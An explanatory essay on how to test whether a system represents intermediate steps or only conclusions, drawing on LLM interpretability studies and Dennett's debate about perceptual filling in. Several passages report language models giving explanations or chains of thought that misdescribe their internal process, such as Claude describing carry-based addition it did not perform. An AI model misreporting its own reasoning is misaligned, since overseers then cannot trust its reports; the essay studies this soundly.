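# How to test whether a system represents its intermediate steps or only its conclusions

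## What is the difference between representing a step and representing only the conclusion?

Brains and computers often reach a result by first reaching other results. A child who adds 3, 4 and 5 may get 7 first and then 12. An adult may have met the sum so often that 12 comes to mind immediately. In both cases 12 is the conclusion, or final result. The 7 is a step, an intermediate result that a later result could depend on, and only the child went through it. An observer who hears only the two answers cannot tell which person went through the step.

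Two adding machines show the difference. Each has three dials, a, b and c, which can be set to any digit from 0 to 9, and a display that shows their sum. In the stepwise machine, one part adds a and b and stores the result in a register, a slot that holds a single number. Another part then adds c to the number in the register. The table machine looks up the sum in a list of all 1,000 possible settings, which its maker worked out in advance. Both machines show the same sum for every setting, but only the stepwise machine has a state that stands for a + b.

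### What "stands for" means

The philosopher David Chalmers writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that most theories of what a mental state is about appeal to the information the state carries, to how the system uses the state, or to both. That suggests a working definition: a state represents something if it carries information about it and the system uses the state because it carries that information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which a person can use to find the way or to soak up spilled milk. The map carries the same information in both cases, but the person uses it because of that information only when finding the way.

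Information alone would not distinguish the two adding machines. Yetman measures it as mutual information, I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average surprise on learning X and H(X|Y) is the average surprise left if Y is already known. If the dials turn at random, a + b has an entropy H of about 4 bits. Reading the register reduces this to zero. Reading the row number in the table machine does too, because the row number identifies a and b, which determine their sum.

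There are eight ways to make 7 from two digits, from 0 + 7 to 7 + 0. In the stepwise machine, all eight put the register in the same state, and the display depends on that state. If somebody overwrites the 7 with a 9 while c is 5, the display shows 14 instead of 12. In the table machine, the same eight settings lead to eight separate rows, and no part of the machine responds to a + b as such. A misprint in one of those rows leaves the other seven correct.

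Many AI researchers, as Chalmers notes, call any internal pattern of activity a representation, and the row number would count by that standard. Some philosophers set a stricter standard than the working definition. Yetman, for instance, also requires that the state support behaviour that persists when circumstances change slightly.

### Why answers and explanations do not settle it

Testing the machines on sums within their range cannot tell them apart. Yetman makes the general point that any finite function a system can compute by processing representations could also come from a look-up table, which retrieves its outputs rather than generating them. The philosopher Ned Block used this idea in 1981 in a thought experiment about a table that mimics his aunt Bertha's conversation. Block asked whether such a thing would be intelligent, but whether a given system works from a table at all is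 a more basic question.

Correct answers are some evidence that a system is not just looking them up if the questions go beyond what a table could contain. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, does not contain 13 × 12. Yetman describes a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small neural network on move sequences from the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of all the ways a game can branch. On games drawn from the full range, 99.98% of the network's moves were still legal, which a plain table could hardly achieve. But this does not show which intermediate results the network went through, and Yetman treats such tests as suggestive rather than conclusive.

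Asking a system how it reached an answer may not reveal its steps, because the explanation may come from a different process than the answer. For example, a speaker on the table machine could play "I added a and b, and then I added c" after every sum. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites psychological studies in which people gave plausible but invented accounts of their own thinking, or failed to notice that someone had switched the outcome of a choice they had made.

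*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The researchers think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate route.

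Ferrara tested self-reports more directly, by altering the internal activity of eight language models and asking them whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' reports scored about 0.5007 over 11,216 paired trials. Yet a simple classifier that read the internal activity detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, so the activity contained information that was missing from the reports. Other experiments have had more favorable results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds "at least a limited, functional form" of awareness of internal states, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence overall as mixed. A model's account of its own steps may therefore be right, but someone has to check it against the model's internal activity.

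### What happens inside a language model

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers. Its simple units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule to the total to produce its own output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's final outputs are close to the ones its developers want. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer, change from one input to the next.

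Chalmers draws a matching distinction between inactive beliefs and active judgements. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but the belief is inactive. A network would store the counterpart of such a belief in its weights and represent an active judgement in its activations. The intermediate sum 7 in 3 + 4 + 5 belongs to one particular calculation, so the activations are the place to look for it.

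A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. It works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model keeps a long list of activations at each token's position, and each layer updates that list, partly with information from earlier positions. In the first layer, the list reflects little more than the token at that position. The model uses the list in the last layer to compute a score for every token that might come next. It then adds one token to the end of the text and repeats the process. Each new token takes a full pass through the layers, which can produce intermediate results that never appear in the text.

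Language models can also write out their intermediate results in a chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before an answer when they are prompted or trained to do so. The model generates each token from the text before it, so a written 7 can serve the same function as the 7 in the register. Chalmers compares this to a person thinking out loud, and warns that chains of thought often misreport the internal process and leave much of it out. In one case from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude wrote as though it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence inside the model that it had.

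### Why a trained network could be either machine

Nobody decides in advance which of the two adding machines a network will resemble. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), developers specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Training scores the network's outputs, and a memorised table and a real calculation can earn the same score on examples the network has already seen.

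A network can change from representing only the conclusion to representing the steps. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Early in training, the network memorised answers. It later learned a general method for computing them, and the memorised answers then disappeared.

A model can also mix the two, computing the step and bypassing it for the same answer. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a path in the model from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut that skipped Texas. Arithmetic may be messier still. Nikankin and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), report that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules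 spread over sets of neurons, rather than one general algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that rules of thumb and exact computation may coexist in the same model. A useful test of such a model measures how much the answer depends on the step, and for which inputs.

Test scores are poor evidence of whether a system represents a step. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, studied a case close to the adding machines, using word problems whose answer is a + b − c and in which the value of a + b never appears. One of the models, Ouro-1.4B, can run its layers up to four times before it answers, and some researchers hope that the extra rounds work as a hidden chain of thought. Its accuracy on a standard set of school word problems rose from 6.5% after one round to 23% after four. But almost all of the gain came with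 the second round, which also improved the model's results on tests without arithmetic, so the higher score is no evidence that the model had started to compute a + b.

The weights should contain the answer, and a model's developers can inspect every one of them, but they are hard to interpret. A large model has billions of weights or more, all unlabelled. Single neurons are little help, because most respond to several unrelated things, so no neuron serves as the register. Lindsey and colleagues had to build a second, more readable network that approximates the original, and even then they got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words.

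### The animal that spins webs

Researchers often study the problem with two-step questions, which require finding one fact and using it to find another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the example "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The conclusion is 8, and the step is "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. This middle fact is usually called the bridge entity, and it corresponds to a + b in the adding machines.

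When asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a model could get to 8 by first representing "spider", or it could have seen webs, legs and the number eight together so often that the question's wording is enough to produce the answer. Asking the model to explain itself would not help much to tell these apart, since any model with some general knowledge can write afterwards that spiders spin webs and have eight legs. An intervention, meaning a change to the activations while the model runs, would help. In one experiment, replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

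Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Each eye has a blind spot, a patch of the retina without receptors, yet people looking at patterned wallpaper see no hole in it. The brain might produce the missing piece of pattern and base what the person sees on that, or it might go straight to the conclusion that the wallpaper continues. The person reports unbroken wallpaper either way. In 1993, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed addressing such disputes by looking for effects that depend on the brain having represented the step and not just the conclusion.

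People who check the reasoning of AI systems also need an answer. Some of them read chains of thought for signs of trouble, which, as Ferrara points out, assumes that the stated reasoning tracks the reasoning the model performed. Others rely on test results, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model can pass by using a shortcut that fails once conditions change, as the table machine would fail if someone added a fourth dial. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and had it suggest what to ask about next. It suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that the patient's description never mentioned. A doctor would want to know whether the model had considered that diagnosis or had only matched one list of symptoms to another.

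## What test did Dennett propose, and why?

When two small spots flash one after the other a short distance apart, people usually see a single spot move from the first place to the second. Psychologists call this the phi phenomenon. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what people would see if the two spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tested this in 1976. The spot seemed to set off in its original colour and switch abruptly to the other colour in the middle of its path, rather than change colour gradually or appear as two separate flashes with no motion.

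Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne discussed this effect, known as colour phi, as one of four puzzles about the timing of experience in *Time and the observer* (1992). Suppose the first spot is red and the second is green. Nothing lights up between them, so the brain must produce the apparent motion. Until the green flash arrives, the brain has no information about the second spot's colour, or even whether there will be a second spot. People nevertheless report that the moving spot turned green before it reached the second position. Goodman wondered how anyone could fill in the places along the path before the second flash happened. The neurophysiologist John Eccles went further and suggested that the conscious mind "plays tricks with time".

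In *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, Dennett (1992) describes a less exotic explanation, which he says is most people's first idea. Experience might run slightly behind events, like a broadcast with a delay. The brain would hold back the red flash until the green one arrived, make a few intermediate frames showing a moving spot that changes colour, insert them between the flashes, and then release the sequence to consciousness. Dennett thought the brain didn't need these frames, and his reasons led him to the test.

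### Why a smooth experience does not require a series of frames

The 1992 argument has three parts:

1. It seems to the subject that a spot moved continuously from left to right.
2. If experience depends on the brain, then the subject's brain represented the spot as moving continuously.
3. It does not follow that the brain produced a continuous series of representations, one for each place along the path.

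Dennett accepts the first two statements but uses the sentence "The moon goes round the earth in an elliptical orbit" to show that they do not imply a series of frames. The sentence represents continuous motion, but it contains no sequence of moon positions, and nothing in it moves. A brain could likewise represent a spot as having moved and changed colour without representing it at each point along the way.

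Dennett thinks the general mistake is to infer the properties of a representation from those of the thing it represents. Pessoa, Thompson and Noë make the same point in *Finding out about filling-in* (1998) by distinguishing a representation's content, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the physical state that carries it. When the word "red" is printed in black ink, for example, the content is the color red and the vehicle is the black ink.

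Dennett argues that the brain can conclude that an object moved and changed colour without picturing the steps in between, even when the experience is as vivid as colour phi. People see the switch on the first trial, with no training. Kolers also gave them a pointer, which they placed on the path as soon as they could after the flashes to mark where the colour had changed, so they were doing more than guessing that it must have changed somewhere. Dennett answers that the pointer's position reflects what the brain had concluded by then, which was that one object had moved and had changed colour at about that spot. A conclusion can include a location without a picture of the object there. Introspection can't settle the question, because it gives a person the content of a representation but no information about the vehicle.

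Dennett also asks who would look at the frames. The brain could make them only after working out that a red spot had moved and turned green, so showing them to another part of the brain would only make that part work it out again. He and Kinsbourne use the name "Cartesian Theater" for the imagined place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience. The name refers to Descartes, who thought that information from the senses had to reach one point in the brain before the mind could be aware of it. Dennett and Kinsbourne found nothing in the brain's anatomy to suggest such a place, and they argued that once one part of the brain has detected a feature, no other part has to detect it again.

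Dennett explicitly allows that the brain might produce intermediate frames. He claims only that it need not, and that the reports of Kolers's subjects cannot show whether it does.

### One label or many points

Dennett illustrates the alternatives with several ways to store a picture of a parrot. A photographic slide holds it in coloured dye, which nobody expects to find in the brain. A bit-map, the usual format for a digital photograph, divides the picture into small points called pixels and stores a number for the colour of each one. A third method, like an unpainted painting-by-numbers kit, stores the outline of each region and a single number for the whole region's colour.

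A bit-map of a plain green square 100 pixels wide holds 10,000 numbers, while the labelled version holds one number and an outline. A process can get the colour at any place from either, so a person whose brain used labels might give the same answers as one whose brain used a bit-map. But colour can spread through a bit-map a few pixels at a time, and a fault can change one pixel without changing its neighbours, whereas a single label covers the whole region or none of it. Dennett uses the term "filling in" only for the point-by-point kind of representation.

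Dennett applied the contrast to an illusion called neon colour spreading. If part of a grid of black lines is red, people see a faint reddish or pink glow across the gaps between the red lines, although the paper there is white. One possibility is that a circuit good at shapes picks out a region, a circuit good at colours detects pink, and the brain attaches the colour to the region as a label. Another is that the brain copies a value for pink to point after point until it reaches the edge of the region. In 1992 Dennett called the choice between these "a good empirical question" and declined to prejudge it. He added that it would be impressive to show the colour spreading slowly outward from the lines.

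Dennett was much surer about the case of a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. In *Filling in*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran point out that the area of sharp vision is only about 2 degrees across, roughly the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Outside it, people cannot distinguish a portrait of Monroe from a blob of the same shape. Yet they see a wall of Monroes long before they could have looked at each one. Dennett thinks it virtually certain that the brain does not copy the sharp portrait hundreds of times. Instead, it identifies one or a few, receives no evidence that the rest are different, and represents the wall as having more of the same.

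The eye is too limited to have taken in all the extra detail from the wall, but the brain could still have produced the rest. To argue that it doesn't, Dennett relies on what he calls the Thrifty Producer Principle, which says that the brain should not spend effort making something nobody will look at. Once the brain has concluded that the wall is covered with Monroes, extra copies would have no use.

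The principle gives a reason to expect labels, but it is no substitute for evidence. Evolution does not guarantee that brains avoid unnecessary work. More importantly, the principle applies only if nothing uses the detail, and a process the subject is unaware of might use it. An experiment could test whether any process does.

### The argument over the blind spot

The blind spot is a harder case than the wallpaper because it has no receptors and sends the brain no signal, while portraits at the edge of vision at least send a blurry one. Crawford (2004), in *Is What You See What You Get?*, gives its size as about 6 degrees by 4.5 degrees, several times the area of sharp vision. Dennett noticed that the philosopher C. L. Hardin had written in 1988 that the brain fills in blue if the surroundings are blue, but had said of plaid only that people are aware of no break in the pattern. Filling in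 plaid would be elaborate work because all the lines would have to match up, yet people overlook the blind spot just as easily in front of plaid as in front of a blue wall. Dennett asked why the brain would fill in the blue if it can manage without filling in the plaid.

Dennett thought that the brain neglects the blind spot. The brain has never received signals from that part of the retina, so no part of it expects any, and it doesn't treat their absence as evidence of a hole. He wrote that the term "filling in" suggests the brain supplies something, when it is "ignoring something".

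Churchland and Ramachandran objected to this. They thought it reasonable to infer that the brain provides something at the blind spot, because nothing in the light reaching the eye corresponds to what people see there. They said that "filling in" was convenient shorthand and did not commit anyone to little pictures in the head. They also asked whether seeing a dog whose middle falls on the blind spot is like learning about the dog in some non-visual way or like seeing a whole dog off to one side. The second answer seems right, since the experience is plainly visual.

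In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) admitted that he had misled Churchland and Ramachandran, and conceded that the brain provides content about the region. It reaches a conclusion about what is there, rather than reaching none. But he denied that it also has to draw the missing piece. His counterexample was a dog walking behind a picket fence. People have a visual experience of a whole dog, not a row of dog slices, yet the brain doesn't seem to need to paint in the parts behind the slats. So an experience can be visual and complete without any filling in, and the choice that Churchland and Ramachandran offered leaves out that possibility.

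In one of their experiments, people looked at a field of bagels, placed so that the hole of one fell on the blind spot. That bagel looked like a solid disk and stood out at once from the others. If the brain assumes more of the same, one might expect it to assume another bagel. Dennett replied that this depends on how much of the surrounding area the brain uses. The area immediately around the hole is all bagel, so more of the same produces a disk. He granted that he could not have predicted the result, and he took it to show that the brain had used only the nearby area, early enough in visual processing for the disk to stand out.

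The bagel example also shows why the choice of effect matters. Standing out from the crowd is a real effect, beyond what the subject reports, and it depends on the brain having represented a disk. But a single label for the whole disk would produce this effect as well as colouring the disk point by point would. Because the effect depends on the conclusion, it doesn't show whether the brain fills in the disk.

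In another experiment, a bar ran through the blind spot, red at the top and green at the bottom. People saw a complete bar but no border between the colours, and they could not say where one gave way to the other. If the brain had coloured the bar point by point, every point would be red, green or some mixture, and there would be a fact about where the colour changed, even if the person could not tell. If the brain had concluded only that the bar was solid, red above and green below, there might be no such fact, just as there is no fact about whether Shakespeare's Falstaff had a sister. The missing border fits the label account well, but it does not rule out a border in the brain that people cannot report, and Dennett did not say that it did.

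Crawford later reviewed the dispute and sided with Dennett on the blind spot. He also reported the complaint from Dennett's opponents that Dennett was prejudging neurobiological data that nobody had yet collected. That complaint has some force against the 1992 paper, which made "ignoring" sound like a finding, but less against the 1993 reply, where Dennett set out what would prove him wrong.

### Jumping to a conclusion and stepping to it

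Dennett now described the disagreement as one between jumping to a conclusion and stepping to it. A brain that jumps concludes that the wallpaper continues across the blind spot and does nothing more. A brain that steps first paints in the missing wallpaper and then treats the painted area as evidence that the wallpaper continues. Dennett called such steps "bogus" because the brain would have made up its own evidence.

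Since the person sees unbroken wallpaper either way, Dennett proposed looking for effects that would occur only if the brain had "represented the step, rather than just the conclusion". He later restated this as a requirement for some effect that nobody can explain unless the detail really is there, and does not just seem to be.

Dennett modeled his test on an experiment on depth perception by Bela Julesz. Julesz used random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of squares filled with random black and white dots, one square for each eye. The squares are identical, except that in one of them a patch of dots is shifted slightly to the side. Neither square shows any shape on its own, but when each eye sees its own square, the patch appears to float in front of the background or sink behind it.

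The table shows how this works, using one row from a very small stereogram. A 1 is a black dot, a 0 is a white dot, and the patch is in bold.

| | Row of dots |
|---|---|
| Left eye | 0 1 1 **0 1 0 0** 1 1 0 |
| Right eye | 0 1 **0 1 0 0** 1 1 1 0 |

The patch is one place further left in the right eye's row, and a new dot fills the gap. An object held close to the face shifts in the same direction between the two eyes' views, so the patch looks nearer than the rest. To find the shift, the brain has to match the sequence 0 1 0 0 across the two rows and detect that its position differs.

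According to Dennett, many researchers before Julesz assumed that the brain discarded such detail early on. By the time the signals from the two eyes came together, it would have kept only a generalisation, such as "more random dots over here". That would be a sensible way to save effort, like the label on the wallpaper, but it would make the floating patch impossible. Both rows above contain five black dots and five white ones, so the summary "random dots, half of them black" fits both. It would still fit both if the patch had moved two places or had not moved at all.

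The argument can be written out. Let L and R be the two patterns of dots, and let g be the process that turns a pattern into a summary. If the brain kept only summaries, the depth that a person sees would be some function f of them:

depth = f(g(L), g(R)).

The depth that people see changes with how far the patch has moved. But g gives the same result for every shift, so f would have the same inputs each time and could not produce that change. Whatever computes depth must therefore have access to something more detailed than the summaries. Dennett concludes that both streams of signals still carried information about each dot. The experiment requires only that they carried information about enough dots for the brain to find the match, but that is far more information than the summary "more random dots" provides.

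The signals meet the working definition of a representation, because the brain uses the information they carry about the dots when it compares the input from the two eyes. The example also shows why a subject's report can be good evidence in one experiment and useless in another. Julesz's subjects said they saw a patch in depth, which the summaries could not explain. They did not say that their brains had kept track of individual dots, and they could not have known.

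The blind spot is harder to test than the stereogram, though. Julesz printed the dots himself, so he knew exactly what detail the brain had received and could move it as he liked. The brain itself would have produced any detail at the blind spot, so an experimenter would have to work out what that detail should be like before looking for its effects. Dennett said that he had not been able to think of a plausible experiment, but that Ramachandran would be able to if anyone could.

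### Why gradual spreading was only a hint

Some of Ramachandran's results already suggested filling in. Researchers can produce a temporary blind patch, or artificial scotoma, by having people stare to one side of an object until it fades from view. *Perceptual filling in of artificially induced scotomas* describes an experiment in which a small square on a background of twinkling dots vanished after about five seconds, and the twinkling appeared in its place. In other cases, people reported that a surrounding red colour bled into the patch.

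This was the kind of slow spread that Dennett had said in 1992 would be impressive. A label applies to a whole region at once, so it cannot spread across the region gradually. He considered whether the brain had labelled the change as gradual when it was not, but found it hard to think why it would. He called the evidence telling, "if not quite conclusive".

The remaining doubt comes from Dennett's own argument about colour phi, in which people see a spot move along a path. He had insisted that the brain need not have represented the spot at each point on the way. Similarly, a person could see colour spread slowly without anything spreading slowly in the brain. It would be inconsistent to reject the report as proof in the first case but accept it in the second. It would help to measure something that depends on how far the spreading has progressed at a given moment, regardless of what the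 person reports.

Even a convincing case against labels would not prove that the brain fills in a region point by point. New findings on the visual cortex had suggested that cells could start to respond to areas of the visual field outside their usual territory. Dennett described two ways this might happen. The brain could use the signals from one small area twice, once for that area and once for the blind area next to it. Or it could close the gap, as if someone had printed a map of the United States on a rubber sheet and pinched Tennessee out of sight from behind, so that Kentucky met Alabama. The view would then be seamless, with nothing in place of the missing region.

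### What a result would license

Dennett stated the test in a sentence and left its assumptions unstated. With S for the step and C for the conclusion, they are roughly these:

1. If the brain reached C by way of S, then it represented S.
2. If it represented S, some process would respond to S and produce an effect, E.
3. If it represented C but not S, E would not occur.

If E occurs, the third premise implies that the brain did not represent C alone. If E does not occur, the second premise implies that the brain did not represent S, and the first then implies that it did not reach C by way of S. Each result is only as reliable as the premises it depends on. A report that the wallpaper looks unbroken would not work as E, because people would give it whether or not the brain represented S, which makes the third premise false.

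In practice the premises are matters of degree, and a ratio expresses how much a positive result should count:

P(E | brain represented S) / P(E | brain represented only C).

For the stereogram, the denominator of the ratio is close to zero, because summaries of the dots can produce the right depth only by luck. Seeing the patch is therefore very strong evidence of filling in. For the bleeding colour, the denominator is small but not negligible, because a brain could label a change as gradual. The bagel that stands out gives a ratio near 1, so it provides almost no evidence about filling in.

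The corresponding ratio for a missing effect depends mostly on how reliably S would have produced it. Suppose a represented step would produce the effect 60% of the time and the conclusion alone never would. Then failing to find the effect favours the jump by 1 to 0.4, or 2.5 to 1. This is some evidence, but much weaker than a positive result from a stereogram. An experimenter who does not know how often the step would produce the effect cannot calculate the ratio.

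A positive result can show that the brain represented S without showing that C depended on S. A third adding machine could look up the sum of 3, 4 and 5 in a table, display 12, and then subtract 5 and store the resulting 7 in a register. A lamp wired to the register would light up for 7, and the test would correctly show that the machine represents a + b. But the machine didn't use the 7 to produce the 12, so overwriting the 7 with a 9 would leave the display unchanged, whereas the stepwise machine would show 14.

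Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) made much the same point about brains in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, a reply to their critics. They agreed it would be an overstatement to say the brain never does anything like filling in. Some processes, including those behind mental rotation, seem to pass through intermediate states. But they warned against assuming that such states are the basis of an experience when they might be an effect of it.

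The same state can also come after one conclusion and be a step towards another. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine a person who sees a bar appear to swing clockwise while a spot flashes somewhere along its path. The person's brain concludes that the bar moved, then represents the movement moment by moment and uses that representation to judge whether the spot flashed before or after the bar went by. Because the representation comes after the conclusion that the bar moved, it cannot have been a step towards that conclusion, but it is a step towards the judgement about the spot. Anyone who claims that a system represents a step therefore has to say which conclusion it is a step towards.

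Julesz's experiment does better than the lamp on the register in this respect. Moving the patch changes the depth people see, so the depth they see depends on the positions of the dots. To show that a conclusion also depends on a step the brain makes itself, an experimenter would have to change that step and find that the conclusion changes with it.

### Two questions in one

Pessoa and colleagues welcomed the test and cited experiments in which they thought the brain had passed it, but they found Dennett unclear about what jumping to a conclusion involves. Sometimes he says that the brain ignores the absence of signals, in which case it has no state devoted to the blind spot. At other times he says that it attaches a label to the region, which would be such a state. The philosopher Alex Byrne replied in *Dennett versus Gibson* (1998) that they had misinterpreted some of Dennett's discussion.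 But both descriptions appear in Dennett's papers, and they lead to different predictions about what a search of the brain would find.

Evan Thompson, one of the three authors, took the criticism further in 1999. He argued that Dennett's passage about jumping and stepping conflates two questions. One is whether the brain represents a region continuously, point by point, or with something like a label. The other is whether the brain supplies premises for an inference or reaches the conclusion without them. In Dennett's example, the brain paints in the wallpaper and then consults the painting, which answers both questions at once and so makes them look like one.

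A brain could fill in a region without taking an intermediate step, by colouring it point by point as its final conclusion about the region and inferring nothing further from it. It could also attach the label "solid disk" to a bagel, without filling anything in, and then infer from the label that this bagel is the odd one out. This second case, which does include an intermediate step, is close to Dennett's own account of the bagel experiment, in which the brain reaches the conclusion about the disk early enough to use it as a premise for the next one.

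Thompson's distinction limits what experiments on filling in can show. Evidence that colour spreads across the visual cortex would be evidence about the format of a representation, but not about whether any later conclusion depended on it. The distinction also means that the test can apply to representations that aren't pictorial. The 7 in the stepwise machine has no spatial extent, so it makes no sense to ask whether the register fills it in point by point. But one can still test whether the machine represented 7 on the way to 12 by looking for an effect that would not occur if it had represented only the 12.

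## Does the brain pass the test when it fills in what the eye did not receive?

Vision researchers had published several results relevant to Dennett's test before he proposed it in 1993. Pessoa and colleagues collected them in 1998, and Dennett was among those who wrote commentaries on their article. Replying to the commentaries, Pessoa and colleagues distinguished a weak and a strong sense of "filling in". In the weak sense, the brain produces some signal about a region instead of ignoring it. In the strong sense, the signal is also laid out like a map, with separate activity for separate parts of the region. A label on the region would count as filling in only in the weak sense.

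### Brightness that spreads from the edges

A plain white disc looks white all over, but most cells in the visual cortex respond more to its edge than to its inside. The brain could measure the contrast at the edge and label the whole disc white, or it could spread a brightness signal inward from the edge. Spreading the signal would take time, so an experimenter might be able to stop it partway.

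Paradiso and Nakayama tested this in 1991 by flashing a disc for 16 milliseconds and then, after a variable delay, a mask for another 16 milliseconds. The mask was a pattern of thin lines, such as a grid or a circle smaller than the disc. When the mask followed the disc by 50 to 100 milliseconds, the middle of the disc looked much darker. With longer delays, the middle hardly changed. The circular mask left a disc with a dark centre, as if the circle had stopped the brightness from spreading inward.

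The timing also depended on distance. The farther the mask's lines were from the edge of the disc, the later the mask had to appear to have its greatest effect. If the signal travels at a constant speed v, it reaches a point at distance d from the edge after a time

t = d / v.

The results were consistent with brightness spreading inward from the edge at 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle per second. At that speed, it would reach a point 5 degrees inside the edge in about 33 to 45 milliseconds.

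Nobody in this experiment saw brightness spread, so the brain cannot simply have labelled a change as gradual, as it might have with the bleeding colours. People saw a disc with a dark middle, and the researchers inferred the spread from the delays that produced the dark middle. A label would not explain why the best delay grows with distance from the edge. The mask also changes the final brightness by disturbing the process while it is running, much as overwriting the register does in the stepwise adding machine. This suggests that the spreading signal is a step towards the white disc that people normally see, rather than a by-product of seeing it.

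Other experiments support the same conclusion. A grey patch looks darker when its surroundings get lighter, even if the patch stays the same. De Valois and colleagues made the surroundings lighten and darken at different rates, and found that the illusory change in the patch shrank drastically above about 2.5 cycles per second. Real changes in the patch's light remained easy to see at those rates. One explanation is that the surroundings reversed before the signal from the patch's edge reached its middle. Rossi and Paradiso later found that larger patches take longer to change, as one would expect if the signal has farther to go.

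In the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet effect, two areas reflect the same amount of light except in a narrow strip where they meet, yet one whole area looks brighter than the other. *The spatiotemporal properties of the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet effect are consistent with 'filling-in'* reports that three methods indicated that brightness information travels at a fixed speed.

Some commentators were unconvinced. Bachmann compared the cells to two alarm clocks that ring together because somebody set them for the same time. A slow, diffuse signal from deeper in the brain might boost cells at the edge and in the middle without anything passing between them. But to explain Paradiso and Nakayama's delays, the boost would have to arrive later at points farther from the edge, which is itself a kind of spread. O'Regan saw no evidence for filling in of the strong, map-like kind. Pessoa and colleagues replied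 that the evidence was strong, though not proof, and brightness is still the best case for this kind of filling in.

### Illusory lines and colours with real aftereffects

Adaptation offers another way to run the test. After people look for a few seconds at lines tilted to the left, vertical lines seem to tilt to the right. Researchers often attribute this tilt aftereffect to cells in early visual areas that respond less after being active for a while. If illusory lines leave the same aftereffect, the brain must have produced some of the activity that real lines produce.

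People see illusory lines in Kanizsa's square, a figure made of four discs with a quarter missing from each. The missing quarters look like the corners of a bright square, with edges running across blank paper. Paradiso and colleagues found in 1989 that adapting to illusory lines changed the apparent tilt of real lines, and vice versa. The effect of illusory lines on real ones was significantly weaker. The researchers explained this by noting that cells that respond to illusory lines are typically found only in V2, the second area of the visual cortex, whereas real lines also drive cells in V1, the first area.

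Recordings from alert monkeys support this explanation. Von der Heydt and colleagues found many cells in V2 that responded to illusory edges as they would to real ones. If the brain had only concluded that a square was there, we would not expect a real line to look tilted afterwards. Illusory edges therefore pass Dennett's test, and the recordings suggest that the brain represents them at particular places.

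Colour has given more mixed results. If a device moves an image along with the eye, so that a border always falls on the same part of the retina, the border fades after a few seconds and the colour outside it seems to fill the area inside. Piantanida used this technique in 1985 to make people see yellow in a region that was physically dark. Yellow light normally makes people less sensitive to the flicker of a small blue light, and the illusory yellow reduced their sensitivity just as much.

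Nerger and colleagues (1993) used a similar method to make a disc of red light look yellow, like the ring around it. In one test, people adjusted a small spot of light on the disc until the spot looked neither reddish nor greenish. The setting they chose changed when the disc looked yellow, although the same red light was still reaching the eye. In another test, people had to detect a faint flash on the disc. The brightness they needed to detect it depended only on the light that was there, not on the colour they saw.

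Nerger and colleagues proposed that adaptation happens at two places in the visual system, and that filling in affects only the second, where the brain compares signals for opposing colours. If so, someone who ran only the flash test would have found no sign of filling in and might have wrongly concluded that the brain did not represent the illusory colour.

Dresp measured sensitivity to a small spot of light at different places in Kanizsa's square. If the brain filled the square with uniform brightness, the spot should be equally hard to see in the centre and near the discs, but it was easier to see in the centre. Pessoa and colleagues thought this negative result was hard to interpret, because how bright an area looks and how easily people detect a spot on it do not always vary together.

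Dennett had left open how the brain produces the tint in neon colour spreading. *Afterimage of Perceptually Filled-in Surface* (Shimojo, Kamitani and Nishida, 2001) used a version of the illusion with four discs, each containing a red wedge, so that the wedges look like the corners of a transparent red square. After staring at it for 30 seconds, people could see an afterimage of the whole square in the opposite colour, including the parts where the screen had shown no red.

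Two of the findings make it unlikely that the brain built this square afresh from the afterimages of the four wedges. The afterimage of the square was stronger when people had seen more filling in while staring, and it alternated with the afterimages of the wedges instead of appearing with them. The researchers concluded that the filled-in surface had itself caused adaptation in the cortex. So the colour seems to be represented during the illusion and to have an effect after it, although the afterimage doesn't show whether the colour spread from point to point.

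### Attention and hidden surfaces

Effects other than adaptation are also available. In a commentary on Pessoa and colleagues, Davis and Driver described experiments with a white bar between two grey shapes. They showed each eye a slightly different image to change how far away the bar seemed. When the bar looked nearer than the grey shapes, people saw a single grey ellipse partly hidden behind it. When the grey shapes looked nearer, people saw a transparent grey ellipse in front of the bar, and the white middle took on an illusory grey tint.

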